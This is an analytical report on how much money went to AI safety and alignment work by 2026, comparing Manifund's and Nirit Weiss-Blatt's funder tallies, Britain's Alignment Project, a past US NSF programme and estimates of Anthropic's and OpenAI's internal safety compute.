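Tallinn and Moskovitz also back Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in July. Its evaluators advise a group of donors on which grants to make, using a faster version of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process. At the launch, donors had tentatively offered about $24 million, including $10 million from Tallinn on condition that others matched it. Lightcone Commons now expects to grant about $45 million in its first round. By November, however, it had not published a list of recipients and had stopped disclosing the amounts from most donors.

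The figures for smaller funders are no more certain. Manifund's $40 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pays for urgent projects, comes from private communication. Trace, a grants database that Manifund also runs, lists $25 million for the same fund and year, and most of that is a lump estimate too. Schmidt Sciences' $20 million is a guess, because the foundation held three calls for AI safety proposals in 2026 and had not announced the winners of any by November. The $10 million for the GTR AI Safety Fund is roughly one year's share of the €50 million that the German investor Jan Beckers promised to spend over three to seven years, which would be about €7 million to €17 million a year.

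Manifund has better data for itself and for BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes small grants. It extrapolated from grants made up to 1 November to estimate full-year totals of $8 million for itself and $11 million for BlueDot. The last figure, $4 million for the Transformative AI Fund, is about what its predecessor, the Long-Term Future Fund, had left when it closed in August.

### Repeated and missing money

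Manifund says some money may appear twice, such as Coefficient's support for BlueDot and the Tactical Opportunities Fund's grants through Manifund's own platform. It thinks these repeats matter little, and the published amounts mostly support that view.

Some money appears twice in the list. The Tactical Opportunities Fund had given $2.8 million through Manifund by November, and the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. Another $11 million would appear twice if Coefficient's money paid for every BlueDot grant. Moskovitz's $29 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $5 million for Lightcone Commons may also come out of the $1 billion from Good Ventures. All of this adds up to about $50 million, less than 3 per cent of the total for 2026. The effect is much larger for a small funder such as Manifund, where nearly 40 per cent of the money moved in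 2026 had come from the Tactical Opportunities Fund.

Donor advice could cause larger double counts, which outsiders can't measure. Longview and Coefficient both recommend grants to other donors, so an adviser and a donor could each report the same gift. Longview also gets money directly from Coefficient. The old Open Philanthropy database lists $16 million in general support for Longview in October 2024. That money would be counted twice only if Longview passed it on as grants instead of spending it on staff.

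The list also omits some funders, most of them small. It leaves out the Future of Life Institute, which gave $7.1 million in 2025, more than Manifund did, and the Navigation Fund, which once announced $20 million a year for AI safety but has since removed the figure from its website. The largest omission is the chipmaker Nvidia's promise of computing power worth $250 million over five years for safety and security research in Britain. The list also has no entry for gifts from Anthropic's staff. Many of them cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

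Many of these funders could also lose money at the same time. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 per cent of their value within two years. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly a stake in one such company, and Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI as well. One commenter thought this might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled. But organisations that had hired people because of the 2026 promises would still have to pay them.

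## A critic's map of the money

Manifund compiles its list for people who work in AI safety. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, tracks much of the same money because she thinks it has distorted public debate. On the map she published in October 2026, funding for organisations concerned with existential risk from AI totals $2.879 billion. Coefficient Giving accounts for $2.034 billion of this, about 71 per cent, and all other donors together account for $845 million.

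She left out another $868 million as too uncertain. Including it would raise the total to about $3.75 billion. Coefficient's share would then be 54 per cent if none of the uncertain money were its own, and 77 per cent if all of it were.

### What the $2.879 billion contains

The total mixes money at different stages. It includes past grants, most of which recipients have presumably received, and capital that organisations moved to affiliated bodies, where it can stay invested for years before anyone spends it. It also includes grants that a fund recommended to a donor, who could still refuse to make them. Finally, Weiss-Blatt added projected commitments for 2026, which still had at least two months left.

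Coefficient's part of the map depends heavily on the projection. McAleese found $336 million in its AI safety grants up to the end of 2023. Coefficient Giving's own figures cover the next three years, including the $1 billion it expects to commit in 2026. Together they total about $1.86 billion, or 91 per cent of Weiss-Blatt's amount for Coefficient. Policy grants could explain some of the remaining $179 million, since Coefficient describes its figures as covering technical safety, security and field-building. If Weiss-Blatt used the same $1 billion for 2026, that unfinished year accounts for about half of Coefficient's part and more than a third of the whole map.

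Her $2.034 billion is easy to confuse with Coefficient's planned giving to all causes in 2026. That is also about $2 billion, but roughly half is for global health, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

Weiss-Blatt's total is not inflated by the standards of the field's own counts, which add up to almost the same amount.

| Period | Count | Amount |
|---|---|---|
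| Up to the end of 2023 | McAleese, Open Philanthropy only | $336m |
| 2024 | McAleese, all sources | $111m |
| 2025 | Manifund | $566m |
| 2026 (expected) | Manifund | $1,852m |
| Sum | | $2,865m |

The close match is partly luck. The table leaves out at least $78 million that the other three main funds gave in 2022 and 2023, and Weiss-Blatt includes capital transfers that McAleese and Manifund do not. Still, anyone who accepts the field's own figures has little reason to reject the size of hers. She and the field disagree mainly about what the money pays for and what it has achieved.

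### From half a billion dollars to a "$1 billion" plot

In December 2023 Weiss-Blatt put the total at half a billion dollars. A second summary later put it at $883 million. In an undated post on X, reproduced in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, she wrote that both figures left out the Future of Life Institute's $665 million in cryptocurrency. Including that money raised the totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, so she settled on "over $1 billion".

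The lower of the two totals passed $1 billion only because of how she valued that gift. If she had valued it at $300 million, as one reader of McAleese's tally suggested, the lower total would have been $800 million, and the higher one would still have been nearly $1.2 billion.

The $1 billion figure reached a much larger audience in November 2025, when the White House adviser David Sacks used it in a post on X. As Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by effective altruist billionaires. He cited Weiss-Blatt's research and a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China but 39 per cent in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He attributed the American result to "propaganda money".

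An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. The spokesperson added that the foundation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage those risks. As Roytburg quotes the reply, the spokesperson defended the purpose of the grants and did not dispute the amount.

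Weiss-Blatt had added up many years of money for efforts to study or reduce existential risk, including grants to university laboratories, but Sacks presented the sum as the price of a publicity campaign. It was about nine times McAleese's total for 2024, the latest full year, so it could not have been close to an annual budget. The poll also does not show that the money affected public opinion, because China and the United States differ in many other ways that could influence how people feel about AI.

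### Did a few donors build the field?

Weiss-Blatt's argument is more careful than Sacks's version of it. She says that a handful of rich donors connected with effective altruism created an "inflated ecosystem" of hundreds of groups, which brought predictions of human extinction into the press and politics. She calls the result a "top down" movement rather than a grassroots one. The donors she names are Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX.

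She also objects to how the groups persuade people. In *Follow the Funding of AI Doom*, an interview on the podcast AI Inside, she criticised the annual AI Impacts survey, which asks AI researchers about the future of the technology. A grant for such a survey, like the one from the FTX Future Fund, pays for research, but it can also influence the public if newspapers report the answers.

Weiss-Blatt gives another example in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), where she complains that a documentary presents Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, as standing between the pessimists and the optimists. His organisation had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk. The grant is less than 0.02 per cent of the money on her map, but it is direct evidence that at least one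 funder paid groups to coordinate what they told the public.

There is strong evidence that a few people supply most of the money. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, contributed most of the $7 billion behind Coefficient's work on all causes, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. They have been involved since the field's early years. Forbes India's *Change agents* describes their $1 million gift to the Future of Life Institute a decade ago and later grants meant to influence AI companies through research, policy advocacy and lobbying.

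Funds that spread decisions among several people can still follow one donor's aims. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had six recommenders for its main round in 2026. They choose among applicants, but the main donor, Jaan Tallinn, decides which problems matter most. Shapira (2026), one of the recommenders, explained in *Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* how the fund decides what to support: "It all comes down to Jaan's philanthropic priorities."

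*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, also treats these donors and organisations as one small sector with its own ideologies and culture. It lists a lack of feedback loops among the sector's difficulties. This lack makes the concentration of funding more worrying, because a donor who backs the wrong research may not find out for years, and few other donors are large enough to correct the mistake. Groups that rely on one funder may also hesitate to criticise it.

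Coefficient Giving seems to see some of this danger. It has welcomed Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund as independent sources of advice for donors, although Longview gets some of its money from Coefficient.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the field is "more fragmented and less sinister" than Weiss-Blatt and Sacks suggest. He also argued that the wealth of the people who worry about a risk is no evidence against the risk. He is right about that, and his point applies to anyone who uses the map to dismiss alignment research. But Weiss-Blatt's claim about how the field grew could still be true even if the danger is real.

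Adelstein's other argument is a better test of whether the donors changed public opinion. If they had, people would presumably share the donors' fears, but he thinks most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which the donors talk about much less.

The donors' choice of audience also counts against Sacks's argument. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that for a decade they spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits and grants aimed at elite institutions. This helped bring people into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. The campaign group ControlAI has only recently begun to pay popular video creators, and its founder, Andrea Miotti, still sees a "massive awareness gap with the public". One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views in 2025, compared with about 8,000 for everything on the group's own channel in 2025 and 2026.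 So the donors very probably shaped expert and government opinion, but there is much less reason to think they caused the public distrust that Sacks complained about.

Not every group in the field depends on these donors. Weiss-Blatt makes an exception for Stop AI, a protest group near San Francisco with four full-time members and about 15 volunteers. It has no large funder, although its predictions are among the most extreme.

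### How much of the map is alignment research

The $2.879 billion is a running total, which matters to anyone reading it as the cost of aligning AI. Spread evenly over the twelve years from 2015 to 2026, it comes to about $240 million a year, which is more than twice McAleese's total for 2024 and about an eighth of what Manifund expects for 2026. The total is also modest next to climate philanthropy. Coefficient Giving estimates that donors spent $9 billion to $15 billion on reducing climate risk in 2023 alone, at least three times Weiss-Blatt's entire total.

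The other reply is that advocacy, journalism and policy work are not research. Tallinn's priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, as Shapira lists them, include liability laws, speed limits on training AI models, and certificates for large data centres. These measures might reduce the danger from AI, but engineers would not learn from them how to make a system do what people intend. A few of the priorities, such as a global off switch, also need technical work.

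A breakdown by donor does not separate research from other spending, so any estimate of the research share involves guesswork. Individual grants from Coefficient provide a minimum. Its grants to Resolution, Redwood Research and the Berkeley centre CHAI, all mainly for technical work, come to at least $241 million. Longterm Wiki (2026) also records $28.7 million over three years for FAR.AI, to expand its technical team and build the field. If the map includes all four, they account for about $270 million, or 9 per cent of its total.

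The true share must be higher, because Coefficient has also made many smaller research grants. Resolution, Redwood and Jacob Tsimerman's institute received $240 million, or 46 per cent, of the roughly $527 million in 2026 grants that outsiders could identify by November. This may overstate the usual share, since large research grants are more likely to make the news. Some older grants are hard to classify. In 2017, for instance, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit, which was building AI systems as well as studying their safety.

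Suppose a third to a half of Coefficient's money pays for technical research. Other donors probably spend a smaller share on it, perhaps a fifth to two-fifths, because several focus on governance and advocacy.

| Donor | Amount on the map | Technical research, low | Technical research, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $2,034m | $678m | $1,017m |
| All others | $845m | $169m | $338m |
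| Total | $2,879m | $847m | $1,355m |

On these assumptions, technical research makes up between 29 and 47 per cent of the money on the map. Some of that research concerns security, testing or reliability, so alignment research alone is probably roughly a third of the total or less. That would be at most about $1 billion over the field's history, and much of it is 2026 commitments that researchers have not yet spent.

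### What a critic's count catches

Weiss-Blatt has used some of the same material as the people she criticises. A commenter on *Map of AI Safety v2*, a directory that people in the field made for themselves, pointed out that an *AI Panic* article had drawn on the earlier work. The directory's 16 categories include conceptual research, empirical research, advocacy, newsletters and podcasts. People in the field already describe the field as much more than research, though they rarely add up what each part costs.

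Weiss-Blatt groups the money by donor, which shows connections that a yearly total does not. A viewer of the documentary could take Harris for an independent voice, and a reader of a grant database would see only one modest payment to his organisation. Someone who starts with the donor can find both that payment and the other groups the donor supports.

She also looks at money that the field's own tallies leave out, such as the Future of Life Institute's $665 million. A reserve of that size gives an organisation influence even before it spends the money, because it can hire staff for the long term and groups that hope for a grant have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

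Spending on persuasion was also growing in 2026. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reported that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement planned to spend that sum on journalism about AI. Ten days later, *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported on the movement's election spending. A strict count of alignment research would exclude all of this, though the spending could still affect how much research gets done. If it helped pass a law requiring companies to show their systems were safe, those companies might have to spend far more on alignment than the campaign cost.

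## Government money and the UK's Alignment Project

McAleese, Manifund and Weiss-Blatt mostly counted private money, but governments pay for alignment research too. Britain's Alignment Project is the easiest to examine because it is a public fund with "alignment" in its name. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks, runs the project with public and private partners.

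In *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government announced the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million (about $20 million). The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and two British public research funders. In February 2026 UK AISI announced another £12 million, which brought the fund to £27 million (roughly $36 million). OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of this. Microsoft, the Australian government's AI Safety Institute and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund also joined.

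Whether the fund was large at launch depends on how one counts other funders' spending. Transformer, in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, estimated that Open Philanthropy had paid for about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. (Open Philanthropy is also the main funder of Transformer, a news site about AI.) McAleese put its AI safety grants for that year at $63.6 million, and Coefficient Giving, as the funder is now called, gives a figure of $168 million. The initial £15 million was therefore well above the narrowest count of Open Philanthropy's 2024 spending and about an eighth of the widest.

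### The first 60 projects

The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Its staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a board then chose 60. These were in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, far more than small funds usually give individual researchers.

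The £27 million averages £450,000 for each of the 60 funded projects. At that average, funding the 41 shortlisted projects that missed out would have cost about £18 million more. Reviewers may have had good reasons to reject them, but the figure gives a rough idea of how much more the fund could have spent on its own shortlist.

The projects come from fields including mathematics, economics, cognitive science and learning theory (the mathematical study of how machines learn from data). UK AISI describes three in detail. In one, LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system with one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little tendency as possible to pursue its own goals.

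The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI. One of their questions is what an AI system should remember and forget, since designers can control a machine's memory in ways they cannot control a person's.

At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli study optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. With today's optimisers, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a model will reach. With theirs, the solutions should follow a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training away from misaligned ones. The project will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. That part could help capability research as much as safety, so a strict count of alignment spending might include only part of the grant, even though the fund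 is devoted to alignment.

The fund also pays for research on control, meaning ways to stop AI systems that attempt dangerous actions. A narrow definition of alignment would exclude this research.

In February the government promised that a second round would open in the summer. It had not opened by August, when applications were closed and a similar programme in 2026 was "unlikely", according to the fund's website, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. The institute still expected to offer other academic grants. So there are no second-round awards to add to the £27 million, and treating that sum as the fund's yearly budget would overstate what it spends.

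Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, called alignment "under-resourced" when the fund launched. He now leads Resolution, which has a $160 million commitment from Coefficient Giving, more than four times the size of the fund.

### What the £27 million measures

OpenAI's contribution is 21 per cent of the total and almost half of the money added in February. Microsoft and Anthropic also support the fund, but their amounts are not public. At least a fifth of the money therefore comes from companies, even though the fund looks like a government programme.

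Their money could easily be counted twice. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said the contribution complements the company's internal alignment work, so OpenAI could reasonably report it as part of its own safety spending. Money from Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund could also be counted twice, because both are on Manifund's list of funders.

At the launch, Amazon's cloud-computing business offered up to £5 million in credits for researchers to run experiments on its computers. The government did not say whether the £15 million included these credits. If it did, the fund started with perhaps £10 million in cash, and if not, the total support was closer to £20 million.

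The second reading is more likely. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute's guide for applicants, describes £15 million as available for distribution to research proposals and mentions a "substantial compute budget" separately. But a credit is worth less than cash to anyone who doesn't need Amazon's computers, and unused credits pay for no research. Credits may also cost Amazon less to supply than their stated value.

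AI model credits can be worth more than the public money they accompany. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, for example, will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Counting both at their full value would make it a £300 million project, of which only a third is government money. The lab does not belong in a count of alignment spending because it will work on biological threats.

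The Alignment Project gives grants to universities and nonprofits, and it also offers for-profit companies venture capital in return for a share of ownership. Such an investment could pay for the same research as a grant, but the investor hopes to make a profit. A count of charitable giving should therefore leave it out, though a count of resources for research should probably include it.

Officials have also used the same number for different stages of spending. In February 2026 the government called the £27 million "available". In March the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the fund in a parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), as distributing "up to £27m". By August the UK AI Security Institute was reporting that the fund had awarded over £27 million. The first two descriptions refer to money the fund could give, and the third to money it had promised to particular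 projects.

None of them refers to money paid. The institute normally pays grants monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their progress, although it may make one payment in advance. It recommended projects of six to 24 months. The fund would pay out £13.5 million a year if every project took 24 months and spent evenly, but nearly all the money could go out in 2026 if every project took six months.

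The table shows how much the choice of rule matters for this one fund.

| What a count includes | Amount |
|---|---|
| The full fund, with Amazon's credits on top | £32m |
| The full fund | £27m |
| The full fund without OpenAI's money | £21.4m |
| One year's payments, if all projects last two years | £13.5m |
| The same, without OpenAI's money | £10.7m |
| Public money only | not published |

The last row matters most for a study of government spending. Even the British government's share comes from several budgets, because the institute, UK Research and Innovation (the main public research funder) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) all contribute.

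### The institute's whole budget

Until the summer of 2026 the institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In a table of research budgets, DSIT (2025) listed £66 million for the institute in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. The department said the later sums were enough to maintain current operations, but warned that the figures were a guide and might not match what it spent.

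Most of this money seems to pay for things other than alignment research. DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) lists three purposes for the £240 million: testing the most advanced models, foundational safety, and helping society withstand the effects of AI. Alignment presumably falls under foundational safety, but DSIT did not publish how much went to each purpose, so alignment's share has to be inferred. By January 2026 the institute had more than 100 researchers and had tested 30 models.

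The fund can account for at most 17 per cent of the institute's budget for 2025/26 and 2026/27 combined. That would be the share if the institute had supplied £21.4 million, which is everything except OpenAI's £5.6 million and surely overstates its contribution. The institute also employs its own alignment team, which advises the grant winners, and those salaries would raise alignment's share of the budget by an unknown amount.

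The UK AI Security Institute's other grant programmes mostly have different aims. Its *Grants* describes the Challenge Fund, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 for research on problems such as cyber-attacks and misuse. Another programme chose 20 projects on risks to society from AI use in areas such as finance, health care and energy. These are AI safety projects in the broad sense, but few are likely to make a human-level system do what people intend.

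In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The money is for testing, research and technical standards, but the Treasury did not say how many years it covers. Spread evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, it would raise the yearly budget from £60 million to £100 million. In *Budget Bytes* (2026), the industry association techUK, which had asked for more money for the institute, welcomed the increase.

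In July, Andy Burnham's new government abolished DSIT and put the institute under the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, as Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reported. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, feared that the reorganisation would take a year, which he compared to three generations of advanced AI models. The institute's future budgets will also appear in a different department's accounts and may not follow the same categories.

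Counting the institute's whole budget as alignment spending would therefore be a mistake, but counting only programmes with "alignment" in their names would miss a good deal. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million, more than twice as much as the Alignment Project. ARIA's Nora Ammann described it as complementary to the fund's work on mathematically rigorous assurances for advanced AI. Such assurances could show that a system will stay within limits people have set, which is very close to the institute's definition of alignment.

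### The American programme that ended

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in February 2023. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a listing on the public-funding tracker HigherGov, gives the programme's total as $20 million. Open Philanthropy gave $5 million of this as a grant for NSF to pass on to researchers, so the federal government contributed at most $15 million. Adding Open Philanthropy's grant to the programme's total would count the $5 million twice and give $25 million.

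The programme supported research on AI systems that stay safe in extreme conditions, and on ways to detect dangerous behaviour. NSF put $10.9 million into the first awards, which went to 11 projects according to ExecutiveGov, a news site about government. One group of methods used distributional reinforcement learning, in which a system learns the range of results an action might have instead of only the average. This can help it avoid actions that usually work but occasionally end in disaster.

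Much of this research would be useful for robots or cars that are far short of human-level AI, so a strict count would exclude it. Open Philanthropy's database nevertheless lists its grant under potential risks from advanced AI.

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) lists two application deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024. Subtracting the first awards from $20 million leaves $9.1 million, close to the $10 million that McAleese entered for the programme in 2024. NSF has since archived the call for proposals and the programme's web page, so the money should count as past spending but not in an estimate for 2026.

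Transformer reported that in July 2025, a week before the Alignment Project began, the White House called for funding similar to Britain's. A count can include such funding only after an agency commits an amount.

### Canada and the governments without a figure

Canada supports alignment research partly through the British fund. Amii (2026), a research institute in Alberta, announced that two of its researchers, Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, were among four in Canada whose projects had won Alignment Project funding. The money came from the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme, which the research organisation CIFAR runs. Adding the British and Canadian programmes together could count these four grants twice, and the mistake would be hard to correct because Canada's contribution to the fund is not public. Australia's contribution is not public either.

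No published count gives a figure for government spending on alignment research in the European Union, Japan, Singapore or China. None of the four is among the Alignment Project's listed backers. Some of their spending may be inside much larger research programmes, where it is hard to find. Britain alone planned to contribute about £2.1 billion to EU programmes in 2026/27, including the research programme Horizon Europe, and a few alignment projects could be overlooked in a budget of that size.

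Leaving these governments out of a total counts their spending as zero. If the Alignment Project's projects lasted two years, it would spend about $18 million a year. If each of the four governments spent that much, together they would add $72 million, raising McAleese's total for 2024 by nearly two-thirds but Manifund's total for 2026 by only 4 per cent. China alone could spend several times that amount, in which case the missing data would matter even for Manifund's total.

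## What AI companies spend on their own safety research

Grant lists and government programmes leave out most of what AI companies spend on their own safety research. For years outsiders had to guess how many people did this work and what each cost. Two Anthropic documents from autumn 2026 made a better estimate possible: a report on how the company divides its compute, and the prospectus for its public share sale. Neither gives safety spending in dollars, but together they suggest roughly $700 million a year for compute alone.

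### The staff-cost method

McAleese made the older estimate, in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, by roughly doubling the wage bill of each company's safety team. He got a total of $32 million a year for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

He guessed that 10 to 40 of Anthropic's 164 employees worked on safety, at a median salary of $360,000. Doubling that salary gives $720,000 per person, but he used $600,000, which puts the total between $6 million and $24 million. His published range is $6.2 million to $32 million, presumably because his model also treats the cost per person as uncertain. A team of 25, the middle of his headcount range, would cost $15 million, nearly half the total for all four companies.

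The team sizes were guesses, and at least one soon proved too low. McAleese estimated that OpenAI had at most 20 safety researchers, but *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that one of the company's safety teams still had about 25 members when it was disbanded in May 2024. Such errors are easy to correct because the spending estimate is proportional to headcount.

The missing compute is a much bigger problem. McAleese puts payroll taxes, insurance and pensions at about 30 per cent of salary, or $108,000 for a researcher at Anthropic. That leaves $132,000 of the $600,000 for offices, travel and all the researcher's computing. By 2026 Anthropic was spending about $2.2 million a year per employee on compute for training, research and internal use. This average comes from doubling an estimated $5.93 billion for six months (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic’s IPO filing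 shows most of its compute goes to R&D*) and dividing by roughly 5,300 staff (Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi). Safety researchers may use much less compute than colleagues who train new models, but the $132,000 would cover their compute only if they used no more than about 6 per cent of the company-wide average.

At the 2026 rate, Anthropic spends about $33 million a day on this compute, slightly more than McAleese estimates all four companies together spend on safety research in a year.

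A headcount also misses research that AI systems do. In April 2026 Anthropic described a safety project that nine AI agents had carried out from start to finish, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The agents closed 97 per cent of a performance gap in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of it in a week. McAleese's method would count about $23,000 for the researchers' week and nothing for the agents' work, because agents have no salaries.

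### Anthropic's 6 per cent

Anthropic found that about 6 per cent of the compute it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of how models work inside) as examples of this safety work. The company calls its figure conservative because, as Aditya Soni reported for Reuters, when computing advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted all of it as capability.

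This rule could greatly affect the reported safety share. Suppose that 6 per cent of a company's research compute goes mainly to safety, 10 per cent serves safety and capability equally, and 84 per cent goes mainly to capability. The safety share is 6 per cent by Anthropic's rule, 11 per cent if the shared work is split evenly, and 16 per cent if all the shared work counts as safety. Outsiders can't tell how conservative Anthropic's figure is without knowing how much of its work serves both purposes equally.

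Anthropic also published a figure of about 12 per cent, and news reports disagree about what it means. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research, which is research carried out by AI agents. Soni and Infobae read it the same way. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, says that 6 to 12 per cent of compute went to safety monitoring, "depending on the type of research being done". "Monitoring" is too narrow a word for this work, but Ghaffary also treats both percentages as safety shares.

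The exception is EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), published more than five weeks after Anthropic's report. It reports that 12 per cent of all research compute went to AI-driven work, which is almost certainly a misreading, since the other four reports agree.

The 12 per cent covers only part of the research, so adding it to the 6 per cent would count some safety work twice. Together, the two figures imply that the agents used at most half of all research compute, since 12 per cent of half is already the full 6 per cent. If they used a quarter, safety would have received 4 per cent of the other three quarters. Either way, a larger share of compute went to safety in AI-driven work than in the rest, perhaps because the largest training runs count as capability research.

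A single week is a small sample, and a big training run that starts or ends during it could change the share considerably. Safety could also have a larger share of the company's researchers than of its chips, since some safety research needs little compute. The 6 per cent figure currently depends on how Anthropic classifies its own projects, but the company plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor such figures from inside the company.

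Anthropic spends 6 per cent of its research compute on safety, which is roughly 4 per cent of all its compute, including the compute that serves customers. That is close to what other people have assumed. In Gan's model of an AI company, safety receives 5 per cent of all compute.

In Dean and Larsen's example of what a company might disclose, 64 per cent of compute goes to capability research and 4 per cent to other research. Other research is therefore just under 6 per cent of all research compute, almost the same as Anthropic's share. But their rule is stricter, because it counts work as capability research if it improves capability at all. A project that was mainly about safety but made models slightly more capable would count as safety research under Anthropic's rule and as capability research under theirs.

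Their example also has a separate 4 per cent for safeguard classifiers, programs that look for signs that customers are misusing a model. A company that added this to its research figure would appear to spend twice as much on safety without doing any more research.

### From a share to a dollar figure

The prospectus gives Anthropic's compute costs but not its safety spending. According to Tom's Hardware, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Anthropic's AI, Claude, cost at most another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use.

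Six per cent of $5.93 billion is about $356 million for six months, or some $700 million a year. Anthropic has not reported either figure, and both depend on assumptions that could be wrong.

The calculation assumes that the July week was typical of the first half of the year, although that half had already ended. It also assumes that the whole $5.93 billion paid for AI research and development, but some of it paid for other internal use, which could include lawyers or salespeople using Claude in their work. Finally, it assumes that an hour of safety computing costs as much as any other hour, which would be wrong if safety teams got older, cheaper chips. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the half-year figure.

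| Assumption | Safety compute, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Original calculation | $356m |
| A fifth of the $5.93bn is not for AI research | $285m |
| Free access to Claude costs nothing | $394m |
| Safety's usual share is 3 per cent | $178m |
| Safety's usual share is 9 per cent | $534m |

The estimate depends far more on the safety share than on the cost of serving free users, so a few more weeks of Anthropic's measurements would improve it more than a better breakdown of the company's accounts.

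The yearly figure is probably also too low because it assumes that the second half of 2026 will cost the same as the first. Thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025. About $2.3 billion of that was in the first half, so spending rose from roughly $5 billion in the second half of 2025 to nearly $9 billion in the first half of 2026. If spending grew by another 80 per cent and safety kept its share, safety compute would cost about $640 million in the second half of 2026 and $1 billion over the year.

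Salaries would add to this spending. If 5 per cent of Anthropic's staff worked on safety, they would cost about $125 million a year, assuming McAleese's old salary estimate plus 30 per cent for taxes and benefits. In 2023 the middle of his range for the safety team was about 15 per cent of the company. The same share today would be nearly 800 people, costing about $370 million a year. Neither share is a reported figure, and salaries may well be higher now.

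Using compute for safety research also means forgoing revenue, which the accounts don't show. Anthropic says customers want more compute than it has, and Gan notes that the prospectus describes its chips as "a single, fungible pool". In the first half of 2026, each dollar spent on serving customers brought in about $6.80 of revenue. At that rate, the $356 million of safety compute could have earned up to $2.4 billion. The forgone revenue is probably smaller, since extra customers might pay less and some chips may not suit their needs.

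Lost revenue does not belong in a count of spending, but it helps explain why a safety team might struggle to get chips at a company with plenty of cash. At the end of June, Anthropic had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments.

### What became of OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of safety compute on 5 July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment*, it promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years to working out how to control AI much more intelligent than people. It also announced a new team for this work, led by Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike.

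OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had already secured by July 2023, not a fifth of everything it would use in future. The promise did not specify how much would be available each year. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it would get 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent every year, or very little until the fourth year.

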